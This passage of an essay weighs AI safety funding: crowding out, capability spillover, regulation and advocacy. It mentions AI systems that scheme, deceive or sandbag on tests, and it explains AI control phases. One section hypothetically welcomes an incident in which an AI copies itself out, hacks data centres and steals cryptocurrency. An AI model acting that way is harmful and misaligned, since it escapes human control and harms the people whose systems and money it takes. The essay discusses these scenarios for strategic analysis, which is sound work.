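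These causes favour some of the donor's four proposals over others. Customers notice when an agent obeys a stranger's instructions, so companies are likely to pay for work on prompt injection. The alignment theory is exploratory, easy to copy and useful mainly against catastrophes, so companies have little reason to fund it. Few customers would pay for verification or for advocacy of stricter rules, and the post recommends both to donors.

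### Is crowding out really complete?

In practice, a gift rarely replaces other spending dollar for dollar. Most of the evidence comes from government grants to charities. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, a study of more than 8,000 charities, put crowding out at about 72%, so each extra dollar of grants raised a charity's income by only about 28 cents. The main reason was that charities that received grants did less fund-raising. *Government support and charitable donations*, a review of many such studies, reports that about two-thirds of estimates show lower donations where government support is higher. However, IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence of crowding out.

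If 72% applied to the prompt-injection grant, the company would cut its own spending by $7.2 million and the total would rise to $102.8 million. To do as much good as a project that displaced no other spending, the grant would need to fund work about three and a half times as valuable per dollar. However, the figure may not carry over to companies. People may donate partly because they enjoy giving, whereas a company that wants secure agents has no reason to care who secured them, so crowding out could be more complete for companies. It could also be less complete, because a company may not trust outside code enough to reduce its own team, or may have fixed its budget before the results came out.

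Grants can also attract other funding. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* explains that a large early gift can help a project get started and signal its quality to other donors. Similarly, a grant in a young research field might show that a method works and lead companies to hire people to develop it. The donor should then be ready to stop paying, because further grants for the same method would increasingly replace company money.

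Another objection is that it matters who does the work. The post agrees, and says that safety jobs at AI companies are not useless. A team that only wants good test scores may train a model to stop showing signs of deception without making it honest. People who care about preventing catastrophe are more likely to notice the difference. So even if the grant does not change total spending, it can have counterfactual impact by improving the quality of the work. That improvement could be worth a lot, but the donor should ask what her team would do differently from the company's own staff, not just whether it is competent.

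Some companies may also pay for work to prevent catastrophe because their leaders care about it. If such a company has decided how much of this work it wants done, the donor's gift can replace some of the company's spending, even on projects with no commercial value.

The post's author thinks funders have made many bad decisions, but that few of them so far came from ignoring this equilibrium. One possible reason is that companies had little commercial interest in work relevant to existential risk until recently. The author believes this interest is now higher and may rise further, and that funding work is much less useful if an AI company could produce it itself within a couple of months. The post gives no figures on company budgets to show that interest was low before or is higher now. A donor who accepts both claims could reasonably and consistently defend her past grants for making agents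 more secure but be much more reluctant to renew them.

A weakness of this view is that a company with no commercial reason to pay for some research may also have no reason to use the results. A donor could fund an excellent test for hidden dangerous abilities, and developers might skip it because it delays each release by a month. The problem is smaller when the results are cheap to use, since a company that would not spend $30 million to invent a safeguard might still spend $100,000 to install it. When the results are also expensive to use, the donor needs some way to make companies adopt them, such as a legal requirement or pressure from insurers.

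## Two views of safety research that also makes AI more capable

A company has little reason to skip a safety method that makes its product better. But such a method may also speed up AI progress, leaving less time to prepare for more dangerous systems. This is called capability spillover. For example, an agent trained to follow instructions more closely deletes the wrong files less often, but it also finishes more of the work that customers pay for. Researchers who study how a model works internally may discover that some of its parts do almost nothing, and engineers can then design a cheaper model without them. If somebody publishes a test to warn governments when agents can run a month-long project alone, developers can train their next models on similar tasks until they pass.

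*Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from an online textbook on AI safety, describes the two as closely connected. For example, a language model that reasons better is better at avoiding harmful answers, but it may also be better at deceiving people.

Some people conclude that safety researchers should avoid making AI more capable wherever they can. Others accept some capability gains because they think the methods that produce them are often the ones that improve safety.

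### Putting protective technologies first

Bostrom proposed differential development in 2002. He wanted people to try to slow down dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences to be in place before many independent groups could build weapons.

The principle is harder to apply when the same research is both protective and dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his coauthors therefore turned the principle into a rule for choosing projects. They say researchers should work on what improves safety relative to general capabilities, and should measure both instead of trusting their intuition. General capabilities are skills that help with almost everything, such as reasoning, planning and following clear instructions. Climate modelling is too specialised to count.

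Suppose a team wants models to detect inputs unlike anything in their training data. More capable models are often better at this. If a 10-point gain in general performance usually brings a 5-point gain in detection, a team whose method produces exactly those gains has done ordinary capabilities research. If the method instead produces the 5-point gain without changing general performance, it has improved safety relative to capabilities.

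Hendrycks and his coauthors think that many topics pass this test, including adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool the model) and trojan detection (finding hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model). Training a model on people's preferences between two summaries often fails the test, because people prefer the work of a smarter model. Hendrycks and his coauthors would rather teach models about promises, fairness and harm, because this gives them less information about how to do tasks in general.

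Hendrycks agrees that the underlying goal is a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but he doesn't want researchers to choose projects by estimating that ratio. Their employers profit from more capable models, and researchers can easily persuade themselves that the safety benefits of their own work justify the capability gains. He thinks they will do better if they aim for almost no measurable gain in capabilities.

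The rule has exceptions. Hendrycks and his coauthors might accept spillover if safety research could no longer advance without it. They also don't want methods that make models worse, because developers would be less likely to use them. Suitable topics can also change. If adversarial robustness became the best way to raise general performance, Hendrycks would expect many capabilities researchers to start working on it, and he thinks safety researchers should then work on something else. A donor worried about crowding out would make the same choice, since companies would be paying for the work.

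But measurement can only detect effects that have already happened. An idea that doesn't improve today's models might still lead to a much better design five years later.

### Keeping results private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, responded to this problem in 2018 by deciding to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Nate Soares explained the decision with two comparisons in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018).

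Soares thought that MIRI could not tell in advance whether its insights into alignment would also help make AI more capable. A theory of alignment might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. Interval arithmetic shows how large a rounding error might be, but nobody can use it to make a computer faster. MIRI would want as many developers as possible to have a theory like that. But a theory of alignment might instead be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to how researchers discovered the systems that can. Publishing that kind of theory might speed up dangerous AI.

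Soares also thought worrying about spillover made MIRI's researchers worse at their jobs. They avoided ideas that might be dangerous to share, which could have included most of the ideas they were looking for. When MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats, researchers reported that they could think more freely. He doubted outsiders would gain much from early results anyway. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and most scientists could sensibly wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

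Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and raise money, and would get less criticism from researchers elsewhere. Other people might waste time rediscovering its results, and they would have less time to build on anything it released late. He accepted these drawbacks because he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall. His evidence was mostly researchers' accounts of their own thinking. Soares said he was describing his reasons rather than trying to convince everyone to do the same.

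Secrecy is less useful if dangerous AI is close. Soares acknowledged that if existing methods were about to produce AGI, a new theory would have little time to influence capabilities research. But MIRI's members disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

Private research is hard for the donor to evaluate, because she already struggles to judge the alignment theory's chance of success and will learn even less if she can't see the results. A private theory also protects nobody until a developer has it. Withholding results therefore makes the most sense temporarily, while a group decides whether to publish them or share them only with people it trusts.

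### Research that more people cannot speed up

Researchers sometimes defend a project by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares later argued that most such projects do more harm than good. His reason is that some research needs serial time, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before.

He illustrates this with a simplified model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work but brings AGI forward by two years. Alignment then fails, even though the exchange seemed very good, because the four long pieces cannot be finished in the remaining 24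 years.

Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of existing models can mostly be divided among many people working at once, but he expects theory to need more serial time. Albert Einstein needed years of concentrated work to develop general relativity, and Soares doubts that a large team could have done it in months. He also thinks that a field often adopts flawed concepts, which a new generation has to learn before someone can replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years of intense effort just before AGI will not be enough. He has also observed that talented newcomers tend to start new lines of research instead of finishing existing ones, which would limit how much hiring helps.

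This argument makes Soares more positive about theoretical research that might advance capabilities, because it also makes progress on the work he thinks will take longest. He still wants researchers to be careful about what they publish. An unusual idea is less likely than a conventional one to speed up AI, but if it does, it may do so by years, whereas somebody else would probably have found the conventional idea within months.

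Soares makes clear that he invented the numbers in his model, and we can't learn from the history of physics whether alignment needs an idea like general relativity. Researchers may also be unable to form the right concepts until they have more capable systems to study. If so, slowing capabilities will also slow the theory, and an extra year will be worth less than his model implies. Still, his argument shows why person-years are a poor measure of what a project contributes. A donor should also ask whether someone could do the same work later with a larger team.

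### Dividing truthfulness into parts

Researchers can sometimes reduce spillover by dividing a goal into parts. Truthfulness in AI models, for example, sounds like a safety goal. Hendrycks and his coauthors divide it into accuracy, calibration, and honesty. A model is accurate if its beliefs about the world are correct, calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if it tells users what it believes.

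Imagine a model that answers 100 questions about which medicines are dangerous to take together. It gets 70 right but gives 95% confidence for every answer. One team could train it on more medical research until it got 85 right. This would protect some patients, but accuracy is mostly a capability, because more knowledge of the world makes a model more useful for many other purposes, including AI research.

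A second team could calibrate the model by training it to report 70% confidence in each answer. This would not require more medical knowledge, and the model would still get only 70 answers right, but a doctor would know that she had to check them. Ideally, its confidence would vary between answers, so that she could concentrate on the doubtful ones.

The third team works on honesty. It might find that on five questions the model represents the correct answer internally but gives a different one because the user seems to want it. Training the model to report the answer it represents would raise its score from 70 to 75 without teaching it any new medicine. If the team judged spillover by this score alone, it would wrongly conclude that the training had improved the model's knowledge. The team should also check whether the model has become better at unrelated tasks.

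A donor could use this division to fund the second and third teams and leave accuracy to the developer, which has commercial reasons to pay for it. Her funding could still affect the pace of AI, however. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop learning from human feedback, points out that companies hesitate to deploy models that confidently say false things. Better calibration might therefore attract more customers and investment even if the model were no more capable. Hendrycks accepts that safety can be commercially valuable, but thinks this speeds up AI far less than direct work on capabilities does. They disagree partly because Hendrycks wants to measure whether a model has become more capable in general, while Christiano also counts the money that a more dependable product attracts.

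### What avoiding spillover would cost

Christiano thinks it would be a bad mistake to avoid all safety work with spillover, because that would exclude realistic ways of making AI safer and delay the adoption of AI only slightly. Researchers make much of their progress by solving problems that exist now, because they can see whether a solution works. Customers care about many of those problems too, so solving them will usually make AI products more valuable. If that counts as spillover, a researcher who wanted to avoid it would have to stay away from robustness, honesty and much of interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

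Suppose two projects need the same number of researchers. One produces 1 unit of safety progress and no capability progress, and the other produces 10 units of safety progress and 1 of capability progress. Christiano would choose the second. He wants people to estimate both the benefit and the harm, and complains that those who worry most about spillover rarely do.

Christiano does not think that making AI more capable is good for safety in itself. OpenAI's leaders have sometimes suggested that progress on capabilities and progress on safety help each other. He accepts that a more capable model will make fewer innocent mistakes, such as crashing a car. But he worries most about systems that try to cause harm, and a system too weak to overpower people is not a threat of this kind. He cares about how safe AI is when it reaches a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner does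 not help.

He is also more cautious about building larger models to study their risks earlier. Most of the research that needs such a model can wait until somebody builds it. He thinks people overvalue being first to do this research, because the easy discoveries will still be there later. But if safety researchers avoided every topic with spillover, they might never make the easy discoveries in those topics.

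Christiano would often blame a company's decision to release a product rather than the research behind the product. OpenAI offered ChatGPT free to the public, and the excitement led competitors to invest more. Anthropic had trained a very similar system earlier and used it for research without publicity. If he is right about these cases, a company can learn from a safety method while avoiding much of its spillover. Before funding research at a company, a donor could ask it to commit to limiting release and publicity, but the commitment would be hard to enforce once rivals had similar products.

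### Methods that companies will use

Each developer has to choose to apply an alignment technique to its own AI systems. If the technique makes a model slower or less helpful, a developer that uses it will lose customers to rivals that don't. Some people therefore prefer methods that keep products useful, even though these methods are also the most likely to help the companies that sell those products.

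In 2026 supporters of safety startups took this argument further, claiming that a new company can spread a safety method faster than a research paper can. An executive who doesn't understand alignment can still decide whether to buy a tool that monitors her company's agents. The startup also learns from her decision whether the tool solves a real problem, whereas a research group can spend years on the wrong problem if its grant-makers stay interested. And once companies can buy a safeguard, governments can require them to use it.

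These supporters compare AI to card payments. A payment passes through several companies before the money moves, and each can look for fraud. Similarly, an agent's action may pass through several services before it has any effect, so a startup can add a check without waiting for a frontier developer.

This conflicts with the advice to fund only what companies will not, because if customers want the product, someone else may build it. Supporters reply that markets can leave obvious gaps for years. Online payments existed in the 1990s, but Stripe, which made them much easier for programmers to set up, was not founded until 2010. Still, we can't infer from one memorable success how long a gap in AI security would last now that so many investors are looking for one. A donor would have to judge each product separately, and having one even six months earlier could be valuable if dangerous systems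 were close.

Critics' more serious worry is that safety research could remove the unreliability that now slows AI down. If agents stop making embarrassing mistakes, companies will deploy them more widely and may take greater risks, while the public may have less reason to demand a pause. Critics add that safety companies tend to change once they depend on revenue, and point to Anthropic, whose founders wanted to make AI safe and which now competes at the frontier. Supporters answer that companies race because of money and national rivalry, and would race with or without better safety tools. This is plausible if the tool comes from a small monitoring startup, but less so if it removes one of the main reasons customers refuse to buy AI products.

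### Speeding up the capabilities that safety research needs

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes a more radical proposal, which gained attention in 2026. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, thinks people may eventually have to hand over most safety research to AI. Models already get a lot of training in tasks like programming, where a computer can check the answer. Safety research also requires judgement about confusing questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether a new alignment theory makes sense. Companies may neglect this skill because it is harder to train and brings in less money.

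Redwood therefore wants to deliberately improve AI systems' ability to do safety research, so that they can do it earlier relative to the point at which they become extremely dangerous. People could then hand the work to weaker systems, which Redwood expects to be less likely to scheme (pretend to be aligned while pursuing their own goals). The systems would also have more time to work before other risks arrived. This applies differential development to capabilities, and it reverses Hendrycks's rule, since the project succeeds only if a model becomes more capable.

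Redwood says that handing over in a rush would be extremely risky and that buying more time would be much better. It expects that making AI more useful in general would clearly speed up AI progress, and thinks this would be a poor use of effort in most circumstances. It admits that any system good enough to take over safety research might already be extremely powerful, or might quickly become so, and offers no particular solution.

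Another difficulty is that a lack of the same skill may be holding back capabilities research. AI developers also have to judge confusing ideas without known answers to check them against, so a model that became better at alignment theory might become better at designing its successor. Researchers found that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers, and this technique contributed to today's reasoning models. Critics also doubt that skill is the main obstacle. If people can't tell whether a model is trustworthy, they can't safely rely on its research, however skilled the model is.

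*diagram early handoff improve conceptual reasoning*, a later post, finds the proposal broadly convincing but lists conditions under which it would backfire. If companies never hand the work over to models, people will still have to check everything, and better reasoning will mostly make the models harder to control. Someone planning to seize power could also use a model with good strategic judgement. The proposal therefore depends on how companies behave and how narrowly they can train a skill. Before funding it, the donor should ask for evidence that training on philosophical questions, for example, doesn't also make a model much better at AI research.

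### The cost of bringing AI forward

Christiano suggests judging a project with a simple formula:

> net value = safety progress − X × acceleration

Acceleration is how much sooner dangerous AI arrives because of the project. X is how much safety the world loses for each month of acceleration. If we measure safety as a reduction in the probability of catastrophe, both terms are in percentage points.

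Suppose a project would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but bring dangerous AI forward by three days, or a tenth of a month. If losing a month raises the probability by 0.05 points, the acceleration adds only 0.005 points and the project is clearly worthwhile. But if alignment depends on slow theoretical work, so that losing a month raises the probability by 2 points, the acceleration adds 0.2 points and the project does more harm than good.

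Soares thinks the world loses a lot of safety for each year that dangerous AI arrives sooner, because hiring more people can't replace lost years. Hendrycks is more concerned that researchers will underestimate the acceleration. Christiano thinks the acceleration is usually small, and guesses that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover, they would speed up AI by less than 1%. The two views therefore differ on how much safety the world loses in total when a project makes dangerous AI arrive sooner.

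## The view that rules and public pressure come first

Companies can choose whether to use what safety researchers discover, unless a law requires them to use it. Some people therefore think donors should fund work on binding rules and public pressure before technical research. A few also argue that research can do harm without such rules. The research might slow down only the careful companies, make dangerous systems profitable enough to release, or prevent the small failures that would have led governments to act.

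### Why careful companies might fall behind

The argument about careful companies, in a version that appeared in 2026, has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
2. Cautious companies, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
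4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers propose than reckless companies will.

Suppose a reckless company needs 12 months to build its next model, and a cautious one needs 13 because it spends a month on safety tests. A lucky breakthrough could close that gap. Researchers then show that companies ought to run another three months of tests. Only the cautious company does so, which puts it four months behind. Investors move their money to the leader, whose better model also helps to design its successor, so the gap keeps growing. The research has therefore made the reckless company more likely to lead. If a law had made both companies run the new tests, the gap would have stayed at one month and researchers would have had more time to solve the remaining problems.

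The premise that leaders improve faster is uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that returns to computing power and data may diminish, which would make catching up easier than pushing ahead. Companies that are behind can also train their models on the leader's outputs, and well-resourced states can steal a model. But large leads could develop if AI systems become good at finding more efficient ways to train their successors.

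Reckless companies are plausibly more dangerous, because they release models with fewer protections against misuse and rely on them internally before they have good evidence of alignment. But two companies may differ only slightly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race between developers and finds that subsidising one of them often makes the outcome safer if it cares much more about safety than its rivals, but can often do harm if it cares only somewhat more. So we can't assume that the world is worse off whenever the slightly more careful of two companies falls behind.

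Adoption is most likely to be uneven when a safeguard takes a lot of money or time and customers don't notice it. A reckless company will install a defence against prompt injection if its customers demand one. Researchers can also make safeguards cheaper or faster to use. If three months of tests shrank to three days, even a reckless company might run them. The argument is therefore much weaker against research that reduces the money or time safeguards take than against research that only shows companies need more of them.

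Even supporters of the argument think the premise that safer companies are slower may be the weakest of the four. They reason that tests use computing power, a model that fails them may need months of retraining, and a company with principles may refuse profitable contracts. They cite Anthropic, which the US government designated a supply-chain risk, preventing federal contractors from using its products. But they acknowledge that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. They expect this to change, and they may be right, but the evidence so far does not suggest that caution slows a company much.

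Whether safety slows a company down also depends on the safeguard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that safer designs can reduce performance. It recommends improving those designs to reduce the loss, and adds that some design choices might improve both safety and performance. It also recommends that developers measure the loss on realistic tasks, for example by comparing a model that reasons in words people can read with one that doesn't.

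More capability might make a company more careful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a hurried but reasonable developer that trades usefulness against safety. If each gain in usefulness is worth less to this developer than the one before, it will give up more usefulness for safety once its AI improves. The leader in a race could then be the company best able to take precautions. However, Redwood says the tradeoff model fits only some of the situations that developers will face, and a company that cares only about winning would not behave this way.

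A related worry applies even if no company is more reckless than the others. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets everyone align many AI systems, though not all, with a small loss in performance. If companies respond by building more powerful systems than they would otherwise have dared, they might use up some or all of the gain in safety, much as drivers with better brakes can drive faster. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces the same model, concludes that technical research alone may not be enough, though it still considers such research plausibly extremely important.

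### Making a risky system good enough to release

Companies hold back an AI system if its failures would make it unprofitable or if their leaders fear what it might do. Safety research can remove either reason without making the system safe enough for everyone else.

Suppose a company's leaders will release a system if they think it has less than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. They accept this much risk because most of the harm would fall on other people. A new safety method cuts the probability from 8% to 4%, and they release the system. If they would have held it back at 8%, the method raises the probability of catastrophe from zero to 4%. If they would have released it anyway, because of competition or because they underestimated the danger, the method halves the probability. When we don't know which is true, the method reduces expected risk only if they were more than 50% likely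 to release the system without it. That likelihood is higher when rivals are close behind, and a rival might release a similar system even if this company does not.

The value of safety research also depends on whether safety comes in degrees. If a partly aligned system does less damage than an unaligned one, nearly all safety research helps. But a system may look safe until it suddenly becomes able to overpower people, in which case only a complete solution would prevent disaster. If that solution is also very hard to find, a little more research is unlikely to produce it but may well bring the system's release forward.

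Theoretical research could then do more good than work on current models, but also more harm. Companies are less likely to do it themselves, so a grant is more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen. But a theory might also supply the last step that makes an almost-safe system profitable, years before anyone else would have found it. People who hold this view have still recommended continuing safety research while its value is uncertain, because a research programme is easier to stop than to start. Critics reply that the opposite is often true, since people whose salaries depend on a programme will resist ending it.

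Wei Dai (2025) makes the argument more precise in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and they are unlikely to allow a release while it is obviously unsolved. They overlook illegible problems, so they may allow a release despite them. For example, everyone can see that an AI agent that keeps deleting files isn't ready, but its developer may not notice that it has no sound way to deal with moral questions that philosophers have not settled. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that making illegible problems legible is more important than solving either kind directly, and that succeeding at this is almost as good as solving the problem.

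This argument assumes that leaders will wait when they can see a problem, but they may not. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. The argument also treats problems as separate, when work on one may help with another. Christiano, for instance, defended learning from human feedback on the grounds that researchers needed experience aligning current models before they could align much more capable ones. A problem can also be partly legible, and researchers who try to solve it may help other people understand it.

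In 2024, critics of safety research argued that most safety work on current models should stop. They said AI systems still failed in obvious and manageable ways, and that fixing these failures would leave only ones that people could not understand or anticipate. They also argued that the research was a free service to developers, who without it would have to face the public with products that visibly went wrong.

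Defenders of the research gave several good replies. A system can have both failures we understand and failures we don't, so leaving the first kind alone does not prevent the second. Engineers usually solve hard problems by first solving easier versions of them, and nobody could have landed a rocket on a barge without first building much simpler control systems. Stopping safety research would not stop capabilities research either, and developers might try to compensate for unreliable products by making them more capable. But the defenders also found it odd that so few people could explain how studying today's language models would lead to safe systems far beyond them. A donor could reasonably ask each research team for that explanation.

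Another concern is that safety research makes AI look safer than it is. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt opposes taking safety jobs at leading AI companies. The worry is that a safety team improves a company's reputation much more than its products, so fewer people support restricting the company. 80,000 Hours replied that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, can be the best career step for some of its readers. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents methods for reading and adjusting a model's internal states, acknowledges a similar risk that companies or countries may race harder if people become less worried about AI systems that deceive them. A team can reduce this risk by stating clearly which dangers its method does not address.

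### Preventing the failures that would have changed people's minds

A warning sign is a visible but limited AI failure that makes companies, governments or the public take the risk more seriously. The post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* compares society's response to a thermostat. After warning signs, people put more effort into safety. This leads to fewer warning signs, so people worry less and reduce their effort. If somebody brings an electric heater into a room with a thermostat, the boiler runs less and the temperature hardly changes. Similarly, if a donor prevents visible failures, companies and governments may put less effort into safety.

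This differs from crowding out because it applies even if the donor's grant increases safety work at first. Safety effort settles at the level that seems adequate to the failures people have seen, not at a level that is safe. AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them might therefore cause very little alarm.

The post divides AI progress into three phases. The phases depend on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting AI systems so that they can't do serious harm even if they try.

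| Phase | Could AI systems take over the world? | What the author wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, even without control measures | Visible failures that lead to stronger rules |
| 2 | Yes without control measures, but not with them | Control measures in use, and evaluations that expose misaligned models |
| 3 | Yes, despite control measures | Systems that are already aligned or willing to accept correction |

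On this view, companies should ideally leave control measures off in phase 1, because the measures would suppress warning signs, and have them running by phase 2. The author is unsure how long the measures take to install, and so when companies should start. Aligning today's models also prevents warning signs, and the author doubts that it helps much in phase 3. The objection about losing warning signs hardly applies to an ambitious alignment theory or a way to verify a treaty, because these prevent few failures now. The author would welcome an incident in which an AI copied itself out of its developer's computers, then hacked more data centres and stole cryptocurrency before people contained it.

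Whether a safeguard does harm in this way depends on what the warning sign it prevents would have achieved. Suppose a safeguard would directly cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, but would also prevent an incident that had a 10% chance of leading to an international treaty. If the treaty would cut the probability of catastrophe by 5 points, losing that chance raises the probability by 0.5 points, and the safeguard does more harm than good. If the incident had only a 1% chance of leading to the treaty, the increase is 0.05 points and the safeguard is clearly worth having.

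The effect is probably often weak. According to the post, preventing warning signs is likely to be only a little harmful, because even without the donor's work, smaller and earlier incidents might have led companies to prevent the larger ones. Governments may also ignore an incident or respond with bad rules. The effect can even reverse if researchers build tools that detect failures nobody would otherwise have noticed, since better monitoring can both prevent harm and produce evidence for stricter rules. Nobody knows exactly when phase 1 ends, so if a company leaves its control measures off for a month too long, the next failure might be a takeover.

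#### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give this kind of argument a philosophical form. A rock climber is certain to fall, and when she is four feet up she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will only help her to fall from higher, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The argument against AI safety measures has the same structure:

- A safety failure will certainly occur.
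- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
- We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

People can reply that safety will improve fast enough to prevent the failure altogether. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because fallible people have to write and apply the safeguards, and because near-perfect safety requires much finer control than causing damage. Others would accept that a failure will occur and try to limit the harm. People can also argue that we may learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one, and that AI might do enough good before it fails to outweigh the damage.

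This argument depends mainly on the climber being certain to fail. If chalk gives her a good chance of reaching the top, we should usually give it to her. The warning-sign argument has a similar weakness. Critics point out that one could use it against almost any alignment work, by saying that some fatal problem will always remain, so we should leave other problems unsolved to build support for a ban. This requires confidence that continuing AI development will end in disaster, and a donor who thinks only that it might should give the argument much less weight.

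#### Is it wrong to let the harm happen?

Many people will object that we should not let strangers suffer to achieve a political effect. The victims of an AI hack have not agreed to be used as a warning, and the harm to them is much more certain than any treaty that might follow. The objection is especially serious for the climber argument, because Cappelen and colleagues define an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They consider it "a bit desperate" to escape the argument by denying that we should avoid actions we expect to make things worse. But many people believe that some duties hold even when breaking them would have better results, and a company's duty to protect its customers may be one of them.

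A donor can take the warning-sign argument seriously without violating any such duty. If she funds verification research instead of prompt-injection defences, she leaves some people unprotected, but so does every donor who chooses one good project over another. A company that switches off a working safeguard in the hope of an instructive accident cannot say the same. It would also damage its own cause, because legislators who discovered the plan would have little reason to trust safety researchers again.

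### Racing leaves less time at each level

Rules might also help technical research by giving it more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against a country hurrying to build AGI before its rivals. They use a model in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay below the level that researchers know how to handle. Researchers can raise that level and test how close the latest system is to it. But if a system is about to cross it, somebody must be able to stop or delay the system, and a race makes this harder. Tests for dangerous abilities are then much less useful, because nobody will act on a bad result. Control measures also depend on somebody being able to stop or delay a system, because they work only up to a certain level of capability.

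Racing also gives researchers less time with each generation of AI. If a race doubles the speed of development, they might have six months instead of 12 to study a generation of systems, or to use them as assistants, before more dangerous ones replace them. Competition may also move people and computing power away from safety.

Supporters of rapid development reply that alignment researchers need capable models, both to study and to help with the research. This is a good reason to doubt that a delay long before AI becomes dangerous would achieve much. But it doesn't refute the argument about generations, because at a slower pace researchers still get every generation of models and have longer to work with each. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists another reason for speed, which is that safety work may be best done just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should get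 as close as possible and then stop. This plan depends on developers being able to stop, which a race makes harder.

It is harder to show that one country should refrain from racing while its rival continues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the usual view with payoffs in which two countries get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They argue that the dangers of a race lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. This makes an agreement more valuable, but a country that is sure its rival will race still has a reason to race too, because 1 is better than 0. They note that the payoffs might understate how bad extinction would be, since it could be worse than a rival's victory, and argue that countries can influence whether their rivals race. The donor's verification project could help countries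 do this.

Many of the dangers that concern Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need political solutions. Alignment research cannot produce an agreement that stops the losing side from starting a war, and democracies need time to debate and pass laws. But opponents of a pause fear that it would drive research underground or into countries with weaker rules, so a badly enforced agreement could remove some of the time it was meant to create.

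### Political money attracts opposition

Political advocacy can provoke opposition that offsets it. In the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, the political group Public First supported Alex Bores, a candidate known for his work on AI safety, and another group, Leading the Future, spent heavily to stop him. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that even $19 million could not win the race for Bores. The nomination went to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start.

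Leicht thinks the fight also made other politicians avoid the subject. Candidates saw that AI money could turn a whole campaign into an argument about AI, and congressional leaders encouraged members not to take a position. He adds that opponents can often derail a political effort with a fraction of the money if it attracts enough attention. So an advocate who doubles her spending may get much less than twice the influence, and might even lose some.

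One primary is weak evidence about advocacy in general. Lasher might have won by more if nobody had spent anything, and the campaign did raise Bores's profile. The donor's fourth proposal is also for drafting rules and explaining them to legislators, which is less likely to provoke an expensive contest than trying to influence elections. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* accepts that AI companies would respond to more advocacy with more lobbying. But it points out that lobbying costs them money, expects the returns to diminish, and thinks the public already distrusts them. It also expects well-prepared organisations to have a lot of influence after a serious incident, and suggests that countries might have been readier for covid if a well-funded lobby had pressed for preparation. However, no strong lobby opposed pandemic preparation, as the paper admits, whereas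 AI companies have a lot to lose.

Leicht himself wants more political spending on AI safety, spread across many organisations with different allies and messages. A conservative concerned about national security and a left-wing critic of technology companies might both support outside audits of AI models, but they will not trust the same advocate. If only a few similar groups represent AI safety, opponents can easily campaign against all of them at once. Leicht also thinks money achieves most when it is spent persuading politicians to care about the issue, and much less once it is spent on winning close elections.

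Advocates can also disagree about which rules to support. According to Leicht, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have created federal rules based on the most ambitious state laws, in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft and admits that this may bias him, but he grants that the groups' strategy was reasonable, since waiting might get them a better law. A donor who funds advocacy is therefore also choosing a strategy, and should ask which compromises a group would accept.

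### Rules need technical methods

A rule is only useful if somebody can tell whether companies are obeying it. If a law forbids releasing any model that would substantially help a novice to make a biological weapon, the regulator needs a test that measures such help and a way to tell whether a model is deliberately doing badly on it. If the law requires companies to keep dangerous models secure, someone has to work out how to prevent theft. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) calls this kind of work technical AI governance, which means using technical analysis and tools to support AI governance.

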